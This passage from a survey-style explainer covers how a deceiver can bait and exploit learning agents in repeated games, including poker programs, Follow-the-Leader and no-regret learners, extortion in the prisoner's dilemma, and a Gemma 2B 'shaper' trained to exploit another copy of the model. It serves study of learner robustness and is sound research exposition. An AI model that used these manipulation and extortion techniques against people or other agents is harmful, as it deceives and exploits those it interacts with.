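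Southey and colleagues found this weakness in Vexbot, which can come to predict that its opponent will always have a winning hand to show. They mention it to explain Vexbot's results against an equilibrium player whose play was not intended to deceive.

Counting bets as well as showdowns offers some protection. If strong hands come up a quarter of the time and the opponent bets three quarters of the time, most of those bets must be bluffs, whatever cards the opponent has shown. The Bayesian method accounts for this when it sums over the hidden cards. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program ignores shown cards, so showing it a few bluffs would affect it only by changing the number of bets it counts. A deceiver could still mislead it by betting unusually often or rarely for a while.

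### Has anyone done this to a poker program?

The case for baiting poker programs rests mainly on arguments and simulations. The closest recorded example involves Brennus, a program described in *Adaptive play in Texas Hold'em Poker* (Maîtrepierre, Mary and Munos, 2008). Brennus has five styles of play and favours the one with the best combination of past winnings and remaining uncertainty. If the best style's recent average winnings drop unusually low, Brennus treats this as a sign that the opponent has adapted, discards all but the last 200 hands and chooses again.

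Each of the basic styles lost to Vexbot when played alone. Brennus switched among them and beat Vexbot by 0.05 a hand, perhaps because Vexbot kept countering a style that Brennus had just dropped. That would be a real drawback of modelling, though nobody intended the switching to mislead Vexbot. The evidence is weak, because luck alone would produce differences of about 0.06 a hand over the ten sessions of 1,000 hands played.

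Although Vexbot was the modeller, it profited from misleading its opponent, PsOpti, in a match of about 300,000 hands. Vexbot raised too much after the first three public cards, which cost it about 0.03 small bets a hand. PsOpti then played as if those raises showed strength and folded too often to bluffs in the last round, where Vexbot gained about 0.07 small bets a hand. PsOpti does not learn from one hand to the next, so each false impression lasted for a single hand.

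Results against human players are also inconclusive. One expert beat Vexbot by 0.022 small bets a hand over 3,739 hands, but luck typically shifts the average by about 0.1 small bets a hand in a match of that length.

The recent programs have not faced a deliberate deceiver either. The test opponents for AlphaExploitem and StratFormer never react to what the program does, and Caen and colleagues leave opponents who change strategy during a match to future work. The *GENSTRAT* figures measure how much a best-responding opponent could win against language models' existing play, not whether an opponent could lead them to form a false model of its play.

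StratFormer's training suggests how a deceiver might approach it. The program tracks how often its opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. During training, Caen and colleagues rewarded a blend of equilibrium play and best response, with the weight on equilibrium set to

0.35 × (1 − exploitability ÷ 0.40)

and to zero for opponents whose exploitability was above 0.40. The program therefore learned to abandon equilibrium entirely against the wildest players. In a real match it does not know its opponent's exploitability and has to judge from the opponent's actions. A deceiver could imitate a compulsive raiser until the program switched to its most aggressive response, then start playing well. Every opponent in training kept to one strategy, so the program had no experience of a player whose early habits were misleading.

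## How much a deceiver gains from a learner that counts past actions

The simplest modeller counts the opponent's past actions and plays whatever would have earned the most against them. Before round t, it gives each of its own actions b a score,

score(b) = Σ u_L(a_i, b), summed over rounds i = 1 to t − 1

where a_i is the opponent's action in round i and u_L is the learner's payoff. It then plays the action with the highest score, settling ties by a fixed order. Players in Brown's fictitious play choose this way, and machine-learning researchers call the rule Follow-the-Leader or Empirical Risk Minimization.

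A deceiver who knows the learner's rule and the payoffs can calculate all the learner's moves in advance. Its deception bonus counts only what its best sequence of actions earns beyond the Stackelberg value, which can leave out a large gain. *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a player earns 6 a round in equilibrium and 7 by always playing its other action. If it plays the first action once in every six rounds and the second in the other five, it averages 14.17 a round. But it could have announced that mixture and earned just as much, so none of the gain counts as a deception bonus.

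### Why a long bait only breaks even

In matching pennies, the crude bait breaks even however long it lasts. Against a learner that shows heads when the counts are level, the deceiver loses 10 by playing ten heads, then wins 10 by playing ten tails. While heads are ahead, each head loses the deceiver 1 and adds one to the lead, and each tail wins it 1 and takes one off, so its wins equal its losses once the counts are level again.

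The deceiver profits when the counts of its past heads and tails are level. After those 20 rounds, the learner shows heads again, so the deceiver wins by showing tails. Tails is then one ahead, so the learner shows tails and the deceiver wins with heads. The counts are level again, and the deceiver has won two rounds without losing any as bait. It would have won all 20 earlier rounds by alternating tails and heads from the start.

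A standard result about Follow-the-Leader extends this to every zero-sum game. A deceiver can beat the game value only through rounds that make the learner change its action, and a long bait followed by one switch produces very few such rounds.

### Ties, stakes and memory

If the learner tosses a coin whenever the counts are level, alternation earns nothing on average in those rounds but still wins all the others, so it averages 0.5 a round. A more cautious learner might shift its probabilities gradually as one side pulls ahead. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, calculate that alternation earns ½ tanh(η) a round against the standard learner of this kind, where η sets how sharply it reacts to a lead. This profit is positive for any η above 0, but when η is 0.1 it is only about 0.05 a round,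 a tenth of the profit against the coin-tossing learner. It approaches 0.5 as η grows.

Unequal stakes make even the crude bait profitable, as in the pool and poker examples, because the learner gives a low-stakes round the same weight as a high-stakes one. If it weighted rounds by their stakes, a single high-stakes loss could cancel out the bait's entire effect.

The learner's short memory also helps the deceiver. Suppose the learner counts only the last five rounds and tosses a coin at ties. Since five is odd, there are no ties once its memory is full. A deceiver who keeps repeating three tails and three heads then wins every round, because whenever it shows tails, it had shown heads in three of the previous five rounds, and vice versa. Old rounds drop out of the count, so the deceiver doesn't have to cancel them.

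At least one person has found such a cycle without knowing the opponent's rule. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had more than 600 people play against computer programs in a simulated market. Two firms each choose how much to produce, and every extra unit lowers the price for both. One program chose the best response to the person's previous output, with small random errors. Against this program, a person who stuck to a fixed output could expect at most 1,458 a round, by producing 54. One participant instead kept repeating four outputs, with slight variations:

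| Person's output | Program's output, without errors | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

Flooding the market drives the program out for a round, and the person profits while it returns. The participant, who afterwards commented "tricked him", averaged 1,520 a round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle.

Another program counted all past rounds, and people took much longer to get ahead against it. Of the 100 highest scorers, none had played against this program and 21 had played against the one that remembered only one round.

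### Eight rounds against a learner that can sit out

A learner might try to protect itself by sitting out whenever the counts are level. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a game where this is possible but does not save the learner. It is matching pennies with an extra action, c, for the learner. The deceiver's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Learner plays a | Learner plays b | Learner plays c |
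|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver plays a | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, ε/T |
| Deceiver plays b | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, ε/T |

Here ε is a number below 1, so the learner's reward for playing c adds up to less than 1 over the whole match. The learner plays a if all three scores are level, as they are at the start. The deceiver alternates b and a:

| Round | Score of a | Score of b | Learner plays | Deceiver plays | Deceiver's payoff | Running total |
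|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | a | b | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | b | a | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | c | b | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | b | a | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | c | b | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | b | a | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | c | b | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | −1 | 1 | b | a | 1 | 5 |

From round 2 onwards, c's score is slightly above zero, so the learner sits out whenever a and b are level. But a single b is enough to make the learner play again, and it then loses to a.

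The deceiver can earn at most 0 by announcing a strategy. If it announces equal chances of a and b, the learner plays c. If it clearly favours one of them, the learner matches that action and the deceiver loses. The best sequence of actions earns 5 in eight rounds, so the deception bonus is 5, and over 100 rounds it would be 51.

### From no bonus to an unlimited one

Ahmadi and colleagues make the bonus arbitrarily large by giving the deceiver an action c too. Action c earns nothing against a or b, but if both players choose c, the deceiver wins B and the learner loses B. The deceiver plays b and a in the first two rounds, which leads the learner to choose c in round 3, when the deceiver also plays c. After losing B, the learner never plays c again, but the deceiver can keep winning 1 a round by alternating between a and b, for a total of B + T − 1.

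Announcing a strategy gains the deceiver almost nothing in this game. If the deceiver announces any appreciable chance of playing c, the learner avoids c. The chance therefore has to be so small that the deceiver's expected winnings over the whole match are less than ε.

In another of their games, the bonus is zero. The deceiver would earn 10 if it played a and the learner played b. But the learner earns 1 from a and nothing from b, whatever the deceiver does, so no record of past play would lead it to choose b.

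A bonus can exist only if past play can change the learner's choice, but another game from the same work shows that this is not enough. The deceiver earns B by playing b, but only in rounds when the learner expects a. Always playing b earns 1 a round, while alternating a and b earns B every other round, so the deceiver gains by steering the learner. However, it could also earn nearly B/2 a round by announcing a mixture with slightly more a than b, so the bonus is close to zero.

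Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the typical bonus by drawing payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and averaging over 500 trials for each setting. They varied the number of actions in 25-round matches and the number of rounds in three-action games. The bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum games, where the two players' payoffs are drawn separately. As the number of actions increased, the bonus rose in zero-sum games but stayed low and fairly flat in general-sum games. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

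A larger zero-sum game may be more likely to contain a high-payoff reply to each of the learner's predictable moves, while a larger general-sum game may be more likely to contain outcomes that suit both players. Much of the difference in how much deception gains comes from the benchmark, which is the payoff from announcing a strategy. In a random zero-sum game, announcing a strategy earns 0 on average. In a general-sum game, announcing the best single action earns 0.5 on average with three actions each and 0.82 with ten. Since no payoff exceeds 1, deception can add at most 0.18 on average in the ten-action game.

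Random payoffs like these almost never produce an exact tie after the first round, so the steady gains in the experiment depend only on the deceiver's ability to predict the learner's moves, not on how the learner breaks ties.

### Finding the best sequence

With two actions and 100 rounds, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences. But the learner's next move depends only on the counts, so for each set of counts the deceiver needs to remember only the order that earned the most. There are just 5,151 possible pairs of counts. Ahmadi and colleagues work through them from the smallest to the largest with the rule

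V(c) = max over a of [V(c − a) + u_D(a, f(c − a))]

where c is a set of counts, c − a is the same set with one fewer a, f gives the learner's response, u_D is the deceiver's payoff and V is the most the deceiver can have earned so far. This method is called dynamic programming.

In the game where the learner can sit out, the table's entry for one a and one b covers two possible orders. If b came first, the deceiver won 1 in round 1 and then another 1 by playing a against b, for a total of 2. If a came first, the deceiver lost 1 and then won 1, for a total of 0. The table keeps only the total of 2.

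The running time grows as k_D² × k_L × T^(k_D), where k_D and k_L are the numbers of actions that the deceiver and the learner have, and T is the number of rounds. It therefore grows exponentially with the number of actions the deceiver has. A match of 100 rounds needs about 177,000 entries if the deceiver has three actions, and 47 trillion if it has ten.

A learner that remembers only the last m rounds needs a different table, because the deceiver has to know which action will drop out next. Each entry now stands for an ordered list of the last m actions. With three actions there are 243 such lists for a memory of five rounds, but about 3.5 billion for a memory of 20. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore offer three shortcuts for games whose payoffs lie between 0 and some maximum H:

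| Method | Guaranteed total | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Use one block of m rounds to fill the learner's memory and the next to profit from it, then repeat | Half the best possible total | Long memory, few actions |
| Find the best block of m/ε rounds, ignoring its first m, and repeat it | (1 − ε) × (best total − mH) | Very short memory, long match |
| Find the repeating cycle with the highest average payoff | Best total minus an amount that does not grow with T | Short memory, very long match |

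The market participant's four outputs are a cycle of the kind that the last method finds.

A guarantee of half the best total is sometimes no better than equilibrium play. In matching pennies with 1 added to every payoff, so that none is negative, the best sequence against a predictable learner earns 2 a round. Equilibrium play, which is tossing a fair coin, earns an average of 1.

Repeating a short cycle doesn't always work against a learner with unlimited memory. In one game that Ahmadi and colleagues construct, the deceiver can win a jackpot only after balancing the learner's scores exactly. Four of its actions move those scores by 11, 13, 17 and 19, so it has to play each of them thousands of times to make the totals cancel. It can't win the jackpot before round 12,901.

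### When the deceiver does not know the rule or the payoffs

Suppose the deceiver knows only that the learner uses one of ten rules, each with a memory of five rounds. If none of the rules randomises, the deceiver can play five actions to which at least two of the remaining rules respond differently, and observe the response. Each test rules out at least one rule, so the deceiver can identify the learner's rule within roughly 50 rounds.

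A single response reveals less about a learner that randomises. Ahmadi and colleagues treat this case like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each candidate rule, the deceiver prepares the sequence of 2m rounds that would score the most in its second half. It then tries these sequences with a standard algorithm that gradually favours the ones that score highest. This guarantees half the best possible total, minus an amount that grows with the square root of (number of rules × m × T). The method also requires a "blank" action, absent from matching pennies, that gives both players zero and so clears the learner's memory.

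Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, go further and hide the payoffs from the player who is trying to exploit the opponent. This player sees the opponent's moves but never finds out who won. Their games resemble rock-paper-scissors: both players have the same options, each round is a win, a tie or a loss, and every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The opponent knows the payoffs and follows a simple rule. Blum and Dutz calculate how many rounds the exploiter may fail to win before it wins all the rest:

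| Opponent's rule | With n actions, at most | With three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the last action | n + 1 | 4 |
| Best response to the action played least often | 3n − 1 | 8 |
| Repeat after a win, otherwise move to the next action | 2n² − 2n + 1 | 13 |

The exploiter can learn the payoffs from the opponent's moves. If the opponent always plays a best response to the last action, the exploiter can play each action once and see which reply beats it. An opponent that responds to the least-used action instead commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome is overdue. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploiter can stop playing scissors. The opponent then keeps playing rock because it expects scissors, and loses to paper every time. The exploiter repeats one action and hides nothing, but its winnings would still count towards the deception bonus, because the bonus measures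 how much a learner can lose by following its rule.

Follow-the-Leader takes longer to beat because each new action has to outweigh the whole record of past actions. The exploiter plays one action once, the next three times, the next nine times and so on. This phase lasts 14 rounds with three actions but 29,525 with ten. Afterwards, the exploiter still mispredicts some moves while it works out the payoffs in more detail. If the opponent remembers only the last r rounds, r repetitions of each action are enough.

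Hiding the payoffs from an exploiter sometimes protects the opponent. A player who always chooses the best response in rock-paper-scissors makes the same moves as one who always chooses the worst response in a version with wins and losses swapped. An exploiter that cannot tell which player it faces cannot guarantee a profit, although it could beat either one if it knew.

### Does computational hardness protect the learner?

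Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence against Follow-the-Leader is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games, so a method that was fast for every game would also give fast solutions to many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best total is just as hard, and so is guaranteeing a total within T^α of the best, for any fixed α between 0 and 1.

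The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies every clause in a list, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The deceiver has two actions for each variable, one to set it to true and one to set it to false, plus an action called Done. The learner has an action for each variable and each clause, and its own Done. If both play Done, the deceiver receives a payoff far larger than any other in the game. The match lasts n + 1 rounds, so the deceiver has n rounds to lure the learner into playing Done.

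With three variables, the learner's actions have these scores after three rounds:

| Learner's action | Score |
|---|---|
| Done | −3 |
| A variable that the deceiver has set once | −4 |
| A variable that the deceiver has set more than once | −2 or higher |
| A clause that the deceiver's choices satisfy | −4 or lower |
| A clause that they do not satisfy | 0 |

Done has the highest score only if the deceiver has set every variable exactly once and satisfied every clause, so the deceiver must solve the satisfiability problem to get the large payoff.

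Assos and colleagues had already proved a weaker result for general-sum games. Their deceiver has to find a route through a network that visits every point once, and if it fails, it can lose as little as one unit of payoff. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) extends the hardness result to learners that shift their probabilities gradually, where the deceiver's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

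These results don't protect the learner in small games. With two or three actions, an ordinary computer can fill in the table for a 100-round match almost instantly. They also don't show that typical large games are hard, since NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. The zero-sum proof also relies on an enormous payoff. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the problem stays hard when all payoffs are whole numbers that are small relative to the length of the match.

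A deceiver can gain without finding the best sequence. Assos and colleagues give a simple method that works in many zero-sum games, even against learners that shift gradually. The deceiver starts from an equilibrium mixture to which the learner has two equally good responses. It splits the mixture into two parts, so that one response is better against the first part and the other is better against the second, and alternates between the parts. In matching pennies, the parts are heads and tails. The deceiver's gain above the game value then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, although it may fall far short of the maximum.

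The exact method is infeasible in a game as large as hold'em. A single "action" in the payoff table is a complete plan for every hand and every sequence of bets, so the deceiver could never list all the possible counts. But baiting a poker program with four failed bluffs and then betting strong hands in larger pots takes only simple arithmetic.

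## Which learning rules can be manipulated

An opponent who predicts a learner's every move wins every round of matching pennies. The learner would have at least broken even by playing one of its two actions throughout, so its regret averages at least 1 a round. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that every deterministic rule has this problem in the worst case. A no-regret learner, whose regret per round shrinks towards zero against any opponent, therefore has to randomise.

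One standard method is exponential weights, which Bard and colleagues' poker program used to mix its prepared responses. With k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, a suitably tuned version has an average regret per round of at most 2h√(ln k ÷ n). In matching pennies, with 1 added to every payoff so that none is negative, the bound is 0.33 over 100 rounds and 0.03 over 10,000.

In a zero-sum game, low regret also limits what an opponent can win. Whatever sequence of actions the opponent plays, some single action would have earned the learner at least the value of the game per round on average, so the learner's average payoff is at least that value minus its average regret. Over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, even a deceiver who knows the learner's exact rule can win at most 0.03 a round on average, compared with 1 a round against a predictable Follow-the-Leader learner.

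### Beating a no-regret learner

Low regret protects a learner less when the players' interests partly overlap. Exponential weights is mean-based, meaning it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly below that of the best action. Formally, any action that trails by more than γT has a probability of at most γ, where T is the length of the match and γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Many popular no-regret rules are mean-based.

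In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan construct a game that defeats all of them. They call the learner's opponent the optimizer, because it knows the learner's rule and plays whatever sequence of actions earns it the most. The optimizer's payoff comes first in each cell. The 0.1 represents a small number that shrinks as the match gets longer.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
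|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid. If it announces Bottom half the time or less, its gains against Right at best cancel its losses. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

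Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always plays the action with the highest score:

| After round | Score of Left | Score of Mid | Score of Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Switches to Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Match over |

The optimizer earns nothing for 550 rounds and then 2 a round for about 450, or about 900 in total. It loses nothing during the bait, whereas in matching pennies a long bait followed by a single switch only breaks even. The learner switches more gradually if it randomises, but Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that the optimizer still earns close to 1 a round in long matches.

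The learner earned 50 in the first half, lost 50 before switching and then earned 0, for a total of 0. No single action would have earned more over the whole match, so the learner's regret, the usual measure of its performance, is 0.

### Swap regret

The learner's mistake shows up only in the rounds when it played Right. The optimizer played Bottom in all 450 of them, so Mid would have earned the learner 450 more. Swap regret counts this kind of mistake:

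swap regret = max over π of Σ [u_L(a_t, π(b_t)) − u_L(a_t, b_t)]

Here a_t and b_t are the optimizer's and learner's actions in round t, u_L is the learner's payoff, and π is a rule that maps each of the learner's actions to a replacement. In the example, the best rule replaces Right with Mid and leaves Left unchanged, so the swap regret is 450. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does.

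Hartline describes Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's standard construction of such a learner. It runs a separate no-regret learner for each action and gives each one a share of every round's payoffs equal to the probability of playing its action. It then sets its probabilities so that it uses each of these learners exactly as often as it plays the corresponding action. In the example, the learner for Right has almost no payoff history when the optimizer switches to Bottom, so it soon recommends Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 a round. With k actions, the bound on swap regret is √k times the bound on ordinary regret.

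*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* also proves that an optimizer cannot earn appreciably more than the Stackelberg value per round, V, from a no-swap-regret learner. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action:

1. Take all the rounds in which the learner played Right. The share of those rounds in which the optimizer played each action defines a mixed strategy.
2. If Right is a best response to that mixed strategy, the optimizer earned no more than it could have by announcing the strategy, so it averaged at most V in those rounds.
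3. If Right is not a best response, those rounds add to the learner's swap regret. A no-swap-regret learner can make such mistakes in only a vanishing share of the match.
4. The same holds for every other action, so the optimizer's total is at most V × T plus an amount that grows more slowly than T.

In Hartline's version of the proof, the optimizer gets at most V + C × r per round, where r is the learner's average swap regret and C is a constant that depends on the game.

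With only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough. There are only three ways to replace the learner's actions: always play the first, always play the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two replacements, and a no-regret learner keeps both small.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proves a converse result, that if some sequence of payoffs causes a learner to have a swap regret of R, there is a game in which an optimizer can earn R/2 more than the Stackelberg value over the match. The proof builds the game around the learner's mistake and gives the optimizer 2^N actions when the learner has N. A learner with high swap regret can therefore be manipulated in at least one game, though it may be safe in others.

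Some widely used rules, such as upper confidence bound (UCB), have no such protection. UCB is for learners that see only the payoff of the action they chose, and it estimates the payoffs of little-tried actions optimistically. According to *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), in games that meet certain conditions, an opponent can give such a learner "honeypot" rewards early on and later earn more than the Stackelberg value.

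### How far the guarantee reaches

The protection can take a very long time to arrive. Hartline illustrates this with a game in which the optimizer wants the learner to play Left, which costs the learner almost nothing (the 0.01 can be any small number):

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Optimizer plays Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because announcing any chance of Up makes Right the learner's better response. But if the optimizer plays Up half the time and the learner keeps playing Left, the learner earns only 0.005 a round less than it would by playing Right, while the optimizer gains 0.5, so the constant C is 100. For a learner designed for payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's bound guarantees that the optimizer earns less than 0.05 a round only after about 22 million rounds. For a learner designed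 for payoffs of at most 0.01, the same guarantee takes about 2,200 rounds.

Private information is a second difficulty. In a Bayesian game, the learner finds out its type, such as how much it values an item for sale, at the start of each round. An optimizer can manipulate the learner even if it runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* gives an example where the optimizer beats the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

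Swap regret has no obvious definition in such games, or in games with several moves, such as poker. Suppose a player bets half the time when holding a queen and half the time when holding a jack. The player could be switching between "bet with both" and "bet with neither", or between "bet only with the queen" and "bet only with the jack". The betting frequencies are the same, but a rule that replaces "bet with both" changes the player's behaviour only in the first case.

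Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) resolve this in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* with a measure called profile swap regret. They divide the record of play into parts, each with one fixed strategy per player, and add up what the learner could have gained by best-responding in each part. Profile swap regret is the smallest total any such division gives. Keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in two-player games of this kind. They also give an efficient learning rule that limits the optimizer's total gain over the Stackelberg value to an amount proportional to √(dT), where d measures the size of the game. In a game as large as hold'em, that limit would allow large gains for a very long time. A learner can efficiently keep profile swap regret low, but calculating it from a record of play is NP-hard, so an outsider may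 be unable to check whether a learner was manipulated.

The guarantee also fails when one optimizer faces several learners, such as a marketplace owner dealing with sellers that each run a pricing algorithm. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) prove that the owner may still be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if every seller has no swap regret. Sellers who randomise independently can still have correlated prices over time, for example if two sellers both charge a high price in even rounds and a low one in odd rounds. Collina and colleagues construct learning rules that prevent manipulation if all the sellers adopt them, but the rules require computing a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can work in every game.

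### Limiting the optimizer may not help the learner

Preventing manipulation does not necessarily help the learner. In the game with Top and Bottom, the optimizer earned 900 by tricking the learner, which earned 0 in total. If the optimizer had announced its best strategy instead, the learner would have played Right and also earned 0. Swap regret compares what the learner earned with what it could have earned against the same sequence of actions, but an optimizer facing a better learner would choose a different sequence.

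A learner can still do badly when its rule holds the opponent to the Stackelberg value. If a buyer bids using a mean-based rule, a seller can arrange the auctions so that the buyer keeps none of the value of what it buys. A rule that held the seller to the Stackelberg value would leave the buyer only as well off as under a monopolist's best fixed price.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, ask which rule earns the learner the most when the learner knows only the probabilities of the opponent's possible payoffs, and the opponent knows the rule and responds in its own interest. They show how to compute the best no-regret rule efficiently. This rule offers each type of opponent a particular long-run pattern of play, and switches to a no-swap-regret rule if the opponent departs from it. Some of these patterns can give the opponent more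 than its Stackelberg value if the learner also benefits.

A learner with no swap regret can also deceive the optimizer. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner that behaves as if it had different payoffs, punishing the optimizer whenever the optimizer tries its Stackelberg strategy. The optimizer ends up with a false model and gives up that strategy, even if it has received correct advice about the game, while the learner's swap regret stays low.

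### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner ends up defecting almost always, because every round of cooperation adds to its regret. Regret is calculated with the opponent's actions held fixed, so it doesn't account for how cooperating now could make the opponent cooperate later.

An agent that takes this into account can earn more, but another player can then extort it. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The extorter defects whenever the agent defected in the previous round, and cooperates with probability 3/4 if the agent cooperated. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate payoff by 1 but raises its expected payoff in the next round by 1.5, so its best response is to cooperate every time. The agent then earns an average of 0.5 a round, and the extorter earns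 1.25.

Unlike the pool shark's trick, extortion doesn't require a false belief. The extorter could tell the other player its rule, and the other player would still do best to cooperate. By the definition of Alon and colleagues, extortion fails the cost condition for deception, because a victim who understands the rule gets what it expects.

### Agents that adapt within an episode

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether trained agents learn to extort each other, using the same payoffs in matches of 100 rounds. They first trained a small neural network against random opponents that react only to the previous round. The network learned to identify its type of opponent and adjust its play within the match without any change to its weights, which is known as in-context learning.

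Weis and colleagues then froze this network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to defect often enough to take the larger share while still getting the frozen network to cooperate. They ran the experiment with two training methods, and the exploiters scored about 0.9 and 1.25 a round. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 a round, so an exploiter can average 1.25 only if its partner averages 0.5 or less.

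Some of these results may not be extortion in the strict sense. The exploiter that earned 0.9 followed a fairly regular pattern, but the one that earned 1.25 behaved erratically, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complex adversarial strategy against that particular network. If so, it may have been confusing its partner rather than extorting it. Computing the best response to the exploiter's actual strategy would be one way to tell, because an extorted partner would already be playing something close to that response.

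### Shaping a language model as it learns

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied a slower kind of adaptation, in which the victim's weights change. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The victim, an ordinary learner, saw the rules and the previous round's result, and updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for influencing what the victim learned.

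After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows the average payoffs per round, and whether the learner could have done better against the shaper's final behaviour:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper | Could the learner have done better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | Yes, at least 1 by always defecting |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | Yes, 0 by tossing a coin |
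| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | No, swerving is the best response |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | No |

In chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The shaper went straight from early in training, and the learner came to swerve. This works like an announced commitment, and the learner was right about what the shaper would do. Stag hunt is a coordination game with two equilibria, one better for both players than the other. Pairs of ordinary learners usually settled on the worse one, but the shaper led its partner to the better one.

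The other two results cannot be extortion. An extorted player must do at least as well by complying as by refusing, and the learner in the prisoner's dilemma earned far less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by defecting. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so the shaper had no bargain to offer. The shaper played heads and tails equally often, so any fixed action would have earned the learner about 0, and its regret was about 0.99 a round. A no-regret learner would have avoided this loss. It is less clear whether the shaper planted a false belief, since the learner's weights may not represent the shaper at all, but the learner certainly responded badly to what the shaper did.

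An ordinary learner given a summary of past play did not produce these effects. The shaper also succeeded against learners with different starting habits, although it needed a longer period of cooperation before it could exploit those that began by defecting more. All the experiments used one small model that chose between two actions, so they provide little evidence about how larger models would fare. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language-model agents. In repeated games, an adaptive opponent trained for profit could reliably exploit agents that had looked strong against fixed opponents.

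### When both sides can be extorted

Two agents that can extort each other may come to cooperate. Weis and colleagues trained two agents against each other after both had learned to extort the frozen network. Each agent pressured the other into cooperating more within a match, and further training reinforced the change. Agents trained with one of the two methods settled into cooperation. Agents trained with the other also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later ended up in mutual defection.

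Starting with trained extorters was not necessary for cooperation. In another experiment, agents played half their matches against each other and half against the random opponents, without being told which was which. They learned to cooperate with each other under both training methods. When Weis and colleagues removed the random opponents, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting. Either change removed the need to work out an opponent's strategy from its play, so the agents did not develop the adaptability that others could exploit.

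*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found a similar pattern with learning-aware agents, which account for how others learn. These agents extorted ordinary learners, and cooperation emerged in groups that contained both kinds. Groups of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. An agent that others cannot shape avoids extortion, but in these experiments the pressure to cooperate came from agents being open to such shaping.

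## Misleading an agent that infers types or goals

An agent that infers its opponent's type from a fixed list will settle on one even if every type on the list is wrong, so a deceiver who knows the list can steer the agent towards whichever wrong type benefits the deceiver most.

### A generous first offer

Alon and colleagues simulated this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, from nothing to the whole unit in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If it refuses, neither gets anything that round.

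The receiver's list contains three types of sender. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, whatever the receiver does. The other two are threshold senders, which try to keep as much of each unit as they can. One keeps at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. A threshold sender usually opens with an offer close to zero and raises it after refusals until it reaches its limit. Once the receiver accepts an offer, the sender repeats it for the rest of the game.

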